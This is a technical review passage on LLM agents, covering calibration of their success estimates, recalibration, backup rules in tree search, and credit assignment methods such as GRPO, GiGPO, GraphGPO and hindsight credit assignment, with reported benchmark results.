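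The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their AUROC. It then rose gradually on the tasks they were failing, and AUROC fell below its starting value. Kaddour and colleagues saw the opposite in Claude Opus 4.5, whose confidence fell. The models, tasks and prompts all differed, so the contrast can't be attributed to one agent judging its own run and the other judging a copy's.

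Whether seeing a tool's results improves calibration may depend on the kind of result. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng et al., 2026) measured a model's average confidence in its wrong answers with and without tools. On HotpotQA, it was 0.86 without tools, 0.91 with web search, and 0.97 after training to use search. On a set of math problems, it was 0.97 without tools, 0.91 when the model could run code, and 0.89 after training to use code. One possible reason is that a search almost always returns something that looks relevant, while a program can fail or print an impossible number. But the tests used a small model with 3 billion parameters, and each tool was tested on a different kind of question, which may explain part of the difference.

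### Recalibration repairs the numbers and leaves the order

Someone who has scores and outcomes from past runs can correct the scores without changing the estimator. Platt scaling, a common method, fits a curve with two parameters:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·z + b))

Here z is the original score, often converted to log-odds, and a and b are the values that best fit the known outcomes. If a is positive, the curve rises, so the scores keep their order. In the ten-run example, such a curve could turn 0.9 into 0.5 and 0.3 into 0.25, which reduces ECE from 0.26 to 0 and leaves AUROC at 0.625.

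Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT's ordinary estimates after the work. This cut ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, whereas asking GPT to look for bugs only brought it to 0.30. They don't say whether they fitted the curve on separate tasks. If they used the same 100 tasks, the 0.01 figure understates the error on new ones. Either way, a rising curve keeps the estimates in the same order, so AUROC would stay at 0.58, which is compatible with guessing. The corrected estimates would be safer to compare with real rewards, but no better for choosing between two patches.

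Raghu and colleagues found the same on 201 runs from Tau2-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks. The agent's stated confidence was nearly always 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. They graded it with the log score, which punishes confident mistakes severely. Before correction, the agent scored far worse than a forecaster that gave every run the average success rate. After Platt scaling it scored very slightly better than that forecaster, while AUROC changed by only 0.01. (It could change at all because they fitted separate curves for different parts of the data.)

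A correction can change how solutions are ranked if it uses more than their scores. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) also feed in the estimator's internal activations, so two solutions with the same score can get different corrected values. On math problems, this improved calibration substantially only for estimators whose rankings were already reliable. For agents, *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) found that a model's internal activations indicated success far more reliably than its written confidence.

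A correction fits one agent on one mix of tasks, so it goes out of date when either changes. *Blind Spots* found that overconfidence grew by two to three points on the harder set. Even estimates that are right on average over all branches are subject to the optimizer's curse.

### Training an agent to predict its own failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to give better forecasts in the first place. With each action, the agent writes the probability that the whole run will succeed. When the run ends, its outcome Y (1 or 0) becomes the label for every forecast c along the way, and each forecast earns the reward

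1 − (c − Y)²

If a run fails, a forecast of an 80% chance of success earns 0.36 and a forecast of 20% earns 0.96. Over many runs, the agent earns the most by stating the true probability. Training compares six runs of the same task and reinforces steps that scored above the group's average, counting both the terminal and forecast rewards. Smaller rewards encourage the agent to write the number in the right format and to vary its forecasts. All of this happens during training, not during search.

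Hathidara trained four versions of an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Expected calibration error (ECE) over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. The agents' success rate stayed at about 20%.

Much of this improvement came from learning to write lower numbers, as Hathidara acknowledges. Only 5.7% of the untrained agent's steps belonged to successful runs, because failed runs last longer. An agent that always wrote 5.7% would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.057 × 0.943 = 0.054, matching the worst of the four versions. About 20% of the first three steps belong to successful runs. Over those steps, a constant forecast would have a Brier score of 0.161, and the trained agents scored 0.137 to 0.157.

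The agents learned something beyond the average. Over the first three steps, AUROC across all tasks rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful runs, up from 49%.

But the agents had mainly learned which tasks they would fail. For good and bad attempts at the same task, AUROC over the first three steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after. On tasks with both outcomes before and after training, AUROC fell slightly for all four versions, though these comparisons used only 7 to 13 tasks and none of the falls was significant. No version met the standard for within-task improvement that Hathidara had set in advance.

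In TextWorld, AUROC within the same task rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three, but the gain disappeared when measured over the whole run. The gain can't be credited to the forecast reward, because a control agent trained only to write its forecast in the right format scored 0.517 over the first three steps, against 0.506 for the agent trained on outcomes.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a similar pattern in coding agents. On 67,074 runs by one model, predictors given the run so far stayed at an AUROC of about 0.50 within the same task, even after 20 turns. On runs by three Llama models, AUROC rose from 0.52 after 2 turns to 0.65 after 20. On the same Llama runs, a predictor given only each model's failure rate on each task reached 0.95 across all tasks.

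A low AUROC early in a run doesn't prove that the estimator is bad. If ten attempts at a task all have a 50% chance of success after two turns, a perfect estimator gives them the same score, and its AUROC is 0.5. These tests also compare separate runs, whereas a search compares actions from the same situation, and the true values of those actions may be further apart.

Separate runs are the right comparison, though, for deciding when to abandon a run. *BAGEN* (2026) stopped runs as soon as the model predicted that it couldn't succeed. This reduced the tokens used on failed runs by 28% to 64% and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues instead counted how many tasks an agent could solve with a fixed number of tokens. They simulated monitors of different quality and found that stopping early helped only if AUROC within the same task reached about 0.84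 to 0.93. The early monitors they tested scored 0.50 to 0.55, and the agent solved more tasks by using its tokens on those it was likely to solve. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) applies Platt scaling to its monitor's score before deciding whether to abandon a run. This calibrates the score but doesn't make it better at distinguishing runs that will succeed from runs that will fail, which early stopping requires.

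## Passing a final outcome back to earlier decisions

Hathidara's training labeled every forecast in a run with the run's final outcome. The simplest methods of crediting actions similarly score an action by the terminal rewards of runs that included it. Some also use the number of actions those runs took afterward. These scores can help choose the next branch in a search or be used in training to change the agent.

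### One tree under three backup rules

Suppose an agent can begin a task by opening a database or by running a web search, and its search tree holds four complete runs through each. Mean backup is the running mean described earlier. Maximum backup instead keeps the best terminal reward R so far:

Q ← max(Q, R)

Discounted backup first multiplies R by γᵏ, where k is the number of actions the run still needed, and then takes the mean or the maximum. With γ = 0.9, the scores are:

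| First action | Rewards of its four runs | Actions still needed in successful runs | Mean | Discounted mean | Maximum | Discounted maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the database | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Run a web search | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.53 |

The mean favors the web search, the maximum gives a tie, and the discounted maximum favors the database.

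Suppose the database was the right place to start, and three runs failed only because the agent then wrote bad queries. An agent that repeated the good query would succeed every time, yet the database's mean score is half that of the web search. The mean estimates Q as defined earlier, so the agent's usual later mistakes lower the first action's score.

If the one success was a lucky guess, the maximum is still 1, and later failures cannot lower it. If each guess has a 5% chance of being right, 20 guesses have a 64% chance of including at least one success. The rewards in the table are the same whether the success came from skill or luck, so the agent would have to repeat the successful branch to tell which.

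*A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) traces this trade-off to work by Rémi Coulom in 2006 and proposes a compromise, the power mean. The power mean raises each reward to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. It equals the ordinary mean when p = 1 and approaches the maximum as p grows. With p = 2, the database scores 0.50 and the web search 0.71.

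For agents, Wei and colleagues list another compromise, which averages the runs through each follow-up action and passes the highest average back to the earlier decision. A follow-up that succeeds once in five tries then contributes 0.2 instead of 1. They recommend the plain maximum for tasks such as programming, where a reliable test gives a pass or a fail.

The choice of backup rule can strongly affect how often an agent succeeds. *Agent Alpha* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2026) describes an agent that searches by carrying out actions in ordinary desktop software. A language model compares all the actions tried from the same point and scores each from −1 to 1. On OSWorld, a set of computer tasks, the agent succeeded 64.3% of the time when backup kept the highest score and 45.4% when it kept the mean. Tree search with mean backup did worse than an agent without tree search, which used the same model,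 GPT-5-mini, and succeeded 54.3% of the time by picking the best of three complete runs.

Tang and colleagues explain that the agent needs only one path that works, and the mean lowers that path's score by including the failures around it. They also argue that the mean is slow to expose a fatal mistake. The second reason is less convincing because a maximum never falls, so if the judge overrates an action once, the action keeps that score for the rest of the search.

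### Credit from sets of complete runs

Training methods usually start from a set of separate runs instead of a tree. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the agent attempts the same task several times, and every action in run m receives the credit

A(m) = (R(m) − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

If two of eight runs succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every action in the successful runs gets a credit of +1.73, and every action in the failed runs gets −0.58. Training makes actions with positive credit more likely and actions with negative credit less likely. If all eight runs end the same way, every action gets zero credit and the agent learns nothing from the task.

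Averaged over many runs, this crude rule still gives better actions more credit. In the earlier example, runs through call B succeed 75% of the time and runs through call A 25%, so B earns more credit. Within one set of runs, however, many actions get the wrong credit. In *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) found that early in training on ALFWorld, about 65% of the actions in successful runs made no progress toward the goal, while 22% of the actions in failed runs did make progress.

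*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced GiGPO, which also compares actions taken from the same state, such as the same shop page. It looks for repeated states in the finished runs, so it needs no extra runs. Each action's return is the terminal reward, discounted once for each action that remained. GiGPO subtracts the average return of all actions taken from that state, optionally divides the difference by the standard deviation of those returns, and adds the result to the GRPO credit.

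Cheng and colleagues went a step further with GraphGPO. It merges all runs of a task into one graph, in which each node is a state and each edge is an action that led from one state to another. It then finds d(s), the length of the shortest known path from state s to success, and gives an action that leads to state s′ the reward

R = r · ω^(d(s′) + c)

Here r is the reward for success, ω is a discount between 0 and 1, and c is the cost of the action, set to 1 in the experiments. If no run succeeded from s′, GraphGPO treats s′ as one step farther from success than the most distant state from which success is known to be possible. Finally, it standardizes the rewards of all actions that leave the same state.

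An example from Feng and colleagues shows how the three methods differ. In one WebShop run, the agent clicks the second item on a results page, sees that it is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and buys it. In another run, the agent clicks "Next Page" from the same results page and never finds the item. The table gives the credit for each click with a discount of 0.9 and a success reward of 1. It leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and the GiGPO and GraphGPO columns show only the comparison within the state:

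| Click on the results page | What followed | GRPO | GiGPO | GraphGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First item (correct) | Purchase | +0.50 | +0.36 | +0.12 |
| Second item (wrong) | Return, then purchase | +0.50 | +0.19 | −0.03 |
| Next page | Failure | −0.50 | −0.54 | −0.10 |

The columns use different scales, so only the signs and the order within each column are meaningful. GRPO gives the wrong item full credit. GiGPO ranks it below the right one but still rewards it, because the agent recovered from the mistake. GraphGPO penalizes it, because the wrong item's page is three actions from success, while the right item's page is one action away. All three methods penalize "Next Page" based on a single failure, even though it might be a good choice on another attempt.

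GraphGPO can also reward actions in failed runs. If a run reaches the results page by a quick route and then fails, the actions on that route still get credit because another run succeeded from that page.

Like maximum backup, though, a shortest path can rest on one lucky success. Cheng and colleagues prove that their method gives more credit to actions that bring the agent closer to the goal, but the proof assumes that an action always has the same effect. *MileGPO* (2026) points out that GraphGPO also doesn't distinguish between two states at the same distance from success, even if the agent nearly always succeeds from one and rarely from the other. *Back to the Definition* (2026) calls the shortest-path reward a heuristic. It uses the same kind of graph to estimate the state value V, and credits an action with γ · V(next state) − V(current state), which is the standard advantage when there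 is no intermediate reward.

GiGPO and GraphGPO both depend on states that recur. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states recurred, partly because untrained agents repeat actions and return to earlier states. A research agent that reads different pages in every run would produce far fewer matches. If no state recurs, GiGPO gives the same credit as GRPO. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups similar observations rather than only identical ones, which finds more matches but risks comparing situations that differ in important ways. Even when two pages are identical, the situations can differ, for example in what the agent has already put in its cart.

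Cheng and colleagues trained agents with all three methods. These are the success rates, with the size of each model in billions of parameters:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B | Sokoban, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9% | 83.3% | 71.4% | 75.0% | 67.1% |
| GiGPO | 90.9% | 94.3% | 73.8% | 78.4% | 76.9% |
| GraphGPO | 92.7% | 95.3% | 78.7% | 80.3% | 87.0% |

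Comparing actions from the same state clearly helped in ALFWorld. GraphGPO beat GiGPO there by only one or two points, which could be chance, but it won by ten points in Sokoban. The extra calculations for assigning credit also add very little time. GraphGPO's took about 0.13 seconds per training round, compared with 217 seconds for running the agent.

The WebShop results are harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues report 56.8% for GRPO with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, almost 15 points below Cheng and colleagues' figure. This gap is larger than any that either team found between these methods on WebShop, so differences in how the teams ran the training may matter as much as how they assigned credit.

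Cheng and colleagues also tried dropping the whole-run credit and keeping only the comparison within each state. In Sokoban, GiGPO's success rate fell from 76.9% to 62.5%, below GRPO's, and GraphGPO's fell from 87.0% to 83.1%. If a state appears only once, there is no other action to compare with the one taken there, so that action gets no training signal without the whole-run credit.

### Training a model to predict the credit

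GRPO and similar methods update the agent's own parameters. A developer can instead train a separate model on the outcomes of past runs and use its predictions to score actions and guide search in later tasks.

Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected the labels for *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* by tree search. An agent built on Phi-3-mini, a small language model, searched on training tasks from WebShop and HotpotQA. It played each new branch to the end, then updated the score of each earlier action on that branch to the mean of the final rewards reached through it. In each finished tree, Zhai and colleagues took the path to the highest reward and paired each action on it with the alternative at that step that had the lowest mean score.

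They then trained Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, to prefer the action on the successful path. The trained model scores an action by

Q(history, a) = β · log( π_trained(a | history) / π_original(a | history) )

where β is a constant and the two π terms are the probabilities that the model gives the action after and before training. An action scores high if training made it more likely. As with Seer, the number only ranks actions.

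On a new task, the agent proposes five actions and executes the one with the highest score. It needs no simulator, doesn't execute the rejected actions and never has to go back. The table gives the average reward on 100 test tasks from each set:

| Agent's model | WebShop, alone | WebShop, with Q-value model | HotpotQA, alone | HotpotQA, with Q-value model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
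| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Zhai and colleagues also ran the Phi-3-mini agent five times and kept the run with the highest true reward. This scored 0.50 on WebShop and 0.34 on HotpotQA. On WebShop, choosing among actions at each step therefore scored higher than picking the best of five finished runs. Labels for single actions also helped, since a model trained on pairs of whole runs reached only 0.50.

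On pairs of actions from new tasks, the Q-value model preferred the right action 83% of the time on WebShop and 67% on HotpotQA. Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference partly to HotpotQA's rewards, which are only 0 or 1, whereas WebShop gives partial credit. The HotpotQA search also stopped at its first success, which left less evidence about the alternatives. The "right" action in these tests is a label from the search, so one lucky success is enough to make every action on its path the preferred one.

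### Labels without a terminal reward

Self-taught lookahead needs no terminal reward at all. Mendes and Ritter (2025), in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, start with an ordinary language model as the value estimator. From each state s, the agent tries several actions in the real environment, and the estimator scores the states they lead to. The new training label for s is

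y(s) = γ · max over actions a of V(s′)

where s′ is the state that follows action a. Reinforcement learning normally includes real rewards in this kind of update, but here every number comes from the estimator. The method works only if the estimator can judge a state more accurately once it is one step closer to the end. A product page, for example, shows whether the item has the right color, while the search results may not.

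The estimator also learns to write the best next action, the page that action leads to and the reason for that page's score before it scores the current page. On a new page, it therefore predicts one step ahead.

Mendes and Ritter trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a value estimator on about 1,500 examples from 50 WebShop tasks, while GPT-3.5 Turbo proposed the actions. On 500 test tasks, the success rate was 26.4% with the untrained Llama model, 36.6% with the trained one, and 40.6% with GPT-4o as the estimator. The agent had three attempts per task in each case, so its success rate with only one attempt would be lower. The version with the trained estimator cost about one thirty-seventh as much per task as LATS.

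The written explanations may be the most important part. In a separate comparison, success was 30% without training, 34% after training on the numerical labels alone, and 42% with the full explanations. These percentages are all even, which suggests a test of only 50 tasks, so the gain from 34% to 42% would be four tasks.

One round of self-taught lookahead moves information back one action. More rounds should move it further, but on WebShop they brought no improvement. Mendes and Ritter attribute this to the website being too complex for the model to simulate more than one step. The maximum in the label may also contribute, because the optimizer's curse tends to make it too high. A discount offsets some of this inflation, but the next round still starts from inflated labels, and no real reward corrects them.

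Mendes and Ritter ran four rounds of training on the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. Performance on the training puzzles rose through the first three rounds, but performance on new puzzles fell before it recovered.

### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a run instead of only its final result. Labeling steps by hand is expensive, so developers increasingly take the labels from tree search, as Wei and colleagues describe. One way to label a step is to continue from it several times and record the share of continuations that succeed. With few continuations, the label is rough. If the true chance of success is 25% and the developer runs four continuations, all four fail 32% of the time, so a useful step gets a label of 0.

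Wei and colleagues note that automatic labeling has so far worked only in narrow fields such as mathematics. A math solution is text, so a model can continue it from any line. To continue an agent's run from an earlier step, the developer must also restore the website or files to their state at that step and pay for the new tool calls. Zhang therefore advises treating process reward model scores as proxies for credit until someone has checked them against real continuations.

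### Labels depend on the agent that produced them

Labels based on what followed an action measure how well that action worked for a particular agent. In Zhang's survey, the quantity is formally different if a different policy is used for the rest of the run, even if the state and the action are the same.

Suppose an agent can download a large dataset or read a short summary of it. A weak agent often makes mistakes with the dataset, so it succeeds 20% of the time after downloading it and 40% of the time after reading the summary. A strong agent succeeds 90% of the time with the dataset and 60% with the summary. An estimator trained on the weak agent's runs correctly learns that the summary is the better choice for that agent. If the strong agent follows this estimator, its success rate drops from 90% to 60%.

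Platt scaling can't repair this error, because the two actions are in the wrong order. More runs by the weak agent won't help either, because they would only make the estimates of its 20% and 40% more precise. Seer's estimator has the same limitation, since its labels come from runs by other language models.

Maximum backup solves part of the problem. If the weak agent handles the dataset correctly even once, the download gets a high score despite the other failures. But if the agent never proposes the right analysis, the download looks worthless under any backup rule, because the search has no successful outcome to pass back. The same limit applies to the labels in self-taught lookahead, whose maximum covers only the actions the agent proposed.

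Zhai and colleagues' results give some evidence of how much this matters in practice. Phi-3-mini, which produced the labels, gained 0.31 from them on WebShop, while the other three agents gained 0.06 to 0.15. They attribute the smaller gains to states and actions that Phi-3-mini's data didn't cover. But the stronger agents also had less room to improve, and all four finished between 0.60 and 0.64. Labels from a weak agent still helped every stronger one, so the best action was probably often the same for all of them.

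A more direct test changes the source of the labels and keeps the agent the same. GPT-4o-mini's average reward on HotpotQA rose from 0.31 to 0.44 with a Q-value model trained on Phi-3-mini's runs, and to 0.46 with one trained on its own runs. The gap is two questions in 100, so the source of the labels made little measurable difference in this case.

GRPO, GiGPO and GraphGPO largely avoid outdated labels because the agent produces new runs after each update, but they discard the information from earlier runs. *TIGPO* (2026) keeps a task's graph between updates so that later attempts can build on it. As the agent improves, recorded links between pages stay correct unless the website changes, but old success rates become outdated.

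## Hindsight credit assignment and what it can add

Backup rules and group comparisons credit an action by what followed it. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) instead uses the probability that the agent had taken the action, given what happened later. Dividing this probability by the action's original probability gives the hindsight ratio. If the ratio is 2, the action is twice as common among runs with this outcome as among all runs. If it is 1, the outcome is as likely after this action as it is on average.

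Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted to fix two weaknesses of ordinary training. Averaging the rewards that followed an action uses only the runs in which the agent took it, so rare actions get poor estimates. Many methods also give the most credit to the most recent actions, even when an early choice decided the outcome. Their method and its later versions for language-model agents change how an agent learns between runs, not how it chooses actions during a search.

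### The action-value identity

Let h(a | s, sₖ) be the probability that the agent took action a in situation s, given that it was in situation sₖ k steps later. Harutyunyan and colleagues proved that

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ Σₖ≥₁ γᵏ · ( h(a | s, sₖ) / π(a | s) ) · rₖ ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, rₖ is the reward k steps later, and γ is the discount. E is an average over runs that start in s and follow the policy from the first action. The left side is the value of one action, but the average on the right includes runs that began with any action, so a run that began with call A can improve the estimate for call B.

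The archive example shows how. Call B returns the document 80% of the time, and the agent then succeeds in 90% of cases with the document and 15% without it. Suppose call A finds the same document in 2 of 15 cases, with the same chances afterwards, which gives its usual success rate of 25%. In 100 runs, the agent gets the document about 11 times through A and 16 times through B. B accounts for 60% of the runs with the document but only 20% of all runs, so its ratio is 3. It accounts for 4 of the 73 runs without the document, which gives a ratio of 0.27. The document turns up in 26.7% of all runs, so

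Q(s, B) = 0.267 × 3 × 0.90 + 0.733 × 0.27 × 0.15 = 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75

If the agent learned the 15% figure only from B's own runs, it would have just 4 examples. The identity lets it use all 73. This works if the rest of the run depends on whether the agent has the document and not on which call found it.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also derived a version that conditions on the total reward R of the run instead of a later situation:

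Q(s, a) = E[ R · h(a | s, R) / π(a | s) ]

This needs only one number from the end of the run, which suits agents that receive nothing but a terminal reward.

### The original experiments and a second attempt

Harutyunyan and colleagues compared both versions with policy gradient on three very small problems, with 100 repetitions each. Policy gradient is a standard training method that makes an action more or less likely according to its estimated advantage.

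In the Shortcut task, the agent moves along a chain of states toward a goal and loses a point with every step. One action jumps straight to the goal, while the other usually moves one state ahead. The version of hindsight credit assignment that conditions on later states learned to take the shortcut faster than policy gradient. When the agent rarely tried the shortcut, this version also estimated the shortcut's advantage more accurately from 1,000 runs.

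In Delayed Effect, the first action decides whether the run ends with a reward of 1 or −1. The states in between look the same either way and give random rewards unrelated to the choice. Conditioning on states withstood this noise best. Conditioning on total reward did about as well as policy gradient, because the total included the noise.

The third problem, Ambiguous Bandit, has two actions that usually lead to different states with similar, noisy rewards. Both hindsight versions beat policy gradient, but only the version based on total reward still did when the agent couldn't see which state it had reached.

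In *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, Schubert (2022) repeated the first two tests 1,000 times each, using the state version. In Shortcut, policy gradient was slightly but consistently better, contrary to the original result. The agents' average reward before training also differed from the original paper's, so the two setups may not have matched. In Delayed Effect, the hindsight method learned slightly faster early on. Its lead was much larger in a harder version with 20 states and 20 wrong actions, where policy gradient could barely learn.

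Schubert traced the method's slow learning to its estimate of h. Hindsight probabilities change whenever training changes the policy, and the estimate lags behind. When Schubert supplied the exact probabilities, the agent learned faster than with either ordinary method. Training the estimate on extra runs from the current policy also helped, but training it on old runs barely helped in Shortcut and hurt in Delayed Effect.

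Dividing one estimated probability by another also causes problems when either is small. In *Hindsight-DICE*, Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam (2023) trained an agent to collect diamonds and avoid fires on a grid, with all rewards paid at the end. At one point, the trained agent stepped left into a fire with probability 0.002 and right to a diamond with probability 0.845. Given a total reward of −100, the estimated hindsight probabilities of these steps were 0.349 and 0.210. Dividing them by the agent's own probabilities gives ratios of about 175 and 0.25. These ratios correctly attribute the low reward to the step into the fire, but such extreme values made training unstable. Capping the ratios made training steadier but slower.

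Velu and colleagues' own method, H-DICE, estimates the ratio with an additional model and beat the alternatives in most of their environments. But for a total reward of −100, it gave both steps the same ratio, so it assigned as much blame to the diamond as to the fire. At least in this case, its credit was more stable but less accurate. Velu and colleagues also expect the version based on total reward to work poorly when rewards are only 0 or 1, as they are in many agent tasks.

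### For a known success, the ratio is Q divided by V

When the reward is 1 or 0, Bayes' rule gives the probability of an action in a successful run:

P(a | s, success) = π(a | s) · P(success | s, a) / P(success | s) = π(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s)

Dividing both sides by π(a | s) leaves

hindsight ratio for success = Q(s, a) / V(s)

For the two calls, with V(s) = 0.35, this gives:

| | Call A | Call B |
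|---|---|---|
| Probability before the outcome | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Action value Q | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Probability given success | 0.571 | 0.429 |
| Hindsight ratio for success | 0.71 | 2.14 |
| Probability given failure | 0.923 | 0.077 |
| Hindsight ratio for failure | 1.15 | 0.38 |

Call A is worse than call B but more probable in hindsight, just as it accounted for most of the successes in the earlier count. Ranking the calls by the ratio instead puts B first.

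V(s) is the same for every action in a situation, so the ratio puts actions in the same order as Q does. *TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) states this result for language-model agents. Multiplying (ratio − 1) by V(s) gives the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). The ratio for failure, (1 − Q) / (1 − V), is computed from the same two numbers. An exact hindsight ratio for success or failure therefore adds no information to the forward values, and a search with exact Q values would make the same choice with or without it.

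Simple counting doesn't help either. In the 100 runs described at the start, B appears in 15 of the 35 successes and in 20 of all 100 runs, so its ratio is (15/35) / (20/100) = 2.14. Forward values give (15/20) / (35/100), which is the same calculation rearranged.

Using the known probability of 0.20 instead of the observed share makes the estimate less precise. In 100 runs, the agent might by chance make call B 15 or 25 times. The ordinary success rate of B adjusts for this variation because it divides by the actual number of calls. Dividing by the expected 20 calls instead raises the standard error from 0.10 to about 0.18.

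### Where a gain can come from

Any gain must therefore come from a better estimate with limited data. One way to get one is to share data between actions, as in the archive example. But forward methods can also do this, by using all 27 runs that found the document to estimate the value of having it, then applying that estimate to both calls.

Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that hindsight probabilities may still be easier to learn than a full model of the environment. An action can lead to many situations, but only a few actions may explain a given situation. There are also usually fewer possible actions than situations, though this point is weaker for language-model agents, whose actions can be almost any text.

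They also describe a gain that came from an inexact estimate. In one version of Delayed Effect, the agent looked only three steps ahead and relied on a learned value for the rest. The exact ratio would have been 1 for both actions, because the middle states look the same whichever action the agent took. The agent still learned, because its estimate of h changed faster than its policy, and the gap between the two happened to push the policy in the right direction.

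A language model's existing knowledge might also help identify which action mattered. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* puts the outcome into the model's prompt instead of training a separate estimator, and *RELACE* (2026) compares the probability the model assigns to the same action with and without being given the outcome.

Mukherjee and colleagues try to collect more useful runs. They train research agents on questions with known answers, and measure how much each action and its result change the probability that the model gives the correct answer. When that probability falls sharply, the method goes back to the point before the action, executes two alternatives and continues one to the end, favoring the one with the better score. It keeps the original run for comparison.

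In one example, the agent had to name the team that basketball player Juwan Howard beat to win his first championship. It had found passages about several finals. One continuation immediately answered "San Antonio Spurs" and failed. Another searched again, found that the opponent was the Oklahoma City Thunder, and succeeded. Because both continuations started from the same history, the difference in outcome can't come from anything earlier in the run.

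Choosing the more promising alternatives makes success look more common than it is under the agent's ordinary policy. To compensate, Mukherjee and colleagues give higher-scoring branches less weight when averaging outcomes.

On questions that require several facts, an 8-billion-parameter agent answered 50.3% correctly when trained with TreeHCA and 48.4% when trained with AT²PO, which branches where the model is most uncertain. For a 4-billion-parameter agent, the figures were 48.5% and 47.6%. Training with TreeHCA took 9% to 11% longer. The gains are small, given that TreeHCA's results had standard deviations of 1.3 and 0.8 points over three repetitions.

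Choosing better places to branch may not account for most of the gain. In a separate test with one repetition, the agent scored 51.8% with places chosen by hindsight and 51.2% with places chosen by uncertainty, using the same credit rule. The method also requires the correct answer, so an agent can't use it to search for an answer nobody knows.

### GraphHCA reduces the ratio to one number per state

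Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, use the Q/V result to avoid estimating hindsight probabilities. They assume that an action always has the same effect, so that taking action a in state s always leads to the same next state s′. They also assume that the chance of success from a state doesn't depend on how or when the agent got there. Then Q(s, a) equals V(s′), and

hindsight ratio for success = V(s′) / V(s)

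The method now has to estimate only one number for each state. Like GraphGPO, GraphHCA merges the runs of a task (eight in the experiments) into one graph. It gives successful endings a score of 1 and failed endings a score of 0, and solves for the others with

V̂(s) = γ · Σₐ q̂(a | s) · V̂(s′)

where q̂(a | s) is the share of visits to s in which the agent took action a. The discount γ is 0.95. Without it, a detour could cost nothing, because merging the runs removes the record of how long each one took. The discount also guarantees exactly one solution, even if the graph contains loops.

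The credit for an action is the change in the logarithm of this score:

credit(s, a) = log V̂(s′) − log V̂(s)

Scores below 0.01 count as 0.01, since zero has no logarithm. An action that moves the agent from a score of 0.2 to 0.4 gets a credit of +0.69, and one that moves it back gets −0.69. Over a run, the intermediate scores cancel, so a detour that returns to the same state gets zero total credit.

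GraphHCA then standardizes the credits of all actions taken from the same state and adds the result to GRPO's credit for the whole run. Standardizing subtracts the average, which removes log V̂(s) because it is the same for every action from s. The step credit that trains the agent therefore compares actions by log V̂(s′), where V̂(s′) is the estimated forward value of the next state. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless present their method as a retrospective alternative to forward-looking credit.

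### What GraphHCA gained, and why

These are the success rates that Zhu and colleagues report, averaged over three repetitions:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B | Sokoban, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.1% | 73.4% | 64.1% | 75.4% | 71.1% |
| GiGPO | 89.5% | 93.8% | 74.2% | 82.0% | 79.0% |
| GraphGPO | 91.0% | 94.1% | 81.3% | 82.0% | 81.6% |
| GraphHCA | 95.7% | 96.9% | 81.3% | 82.4% | 84.0% |

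The best evidence for GraphHCA comes from ALFWorld, where it beat GraphGPO by 4.7 and 2.8 points and also exceeded the GraphGPO results that Cheng and colleagues had reported. In WebShop it had almost no advantage in success rate. Its 2.4-point lead in Sokoban is smaller than the 4-point standard deviation of GraphGPO's results there. Cheng and colleagues had also reported 87.0% for GraphGPO in Sokoban with a model of the same size, which is higher than GraphHCA's score.

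The extra computation is negligible. Building the graph took 0.028 seconds per training round and calculating the credit took 0.110 seconds, about 0.06% of the total. Running the agent took 184 seconds. Prompting the model with the outcome, as *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* does, took about 10 seconds.

Most of the gain over GraphGPO seems to come from averaging over what the agent did next. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the average in the recursion with a maximum, the smaller model's success rate in ALFWorld fell from 95.7% to 90.1%, close to GraphGPO's 91.0%. With the maximum, a state's score depends only on its shortest known path to success, as in GraphGPO. The average also reflects how often the agent succeeds from that state.

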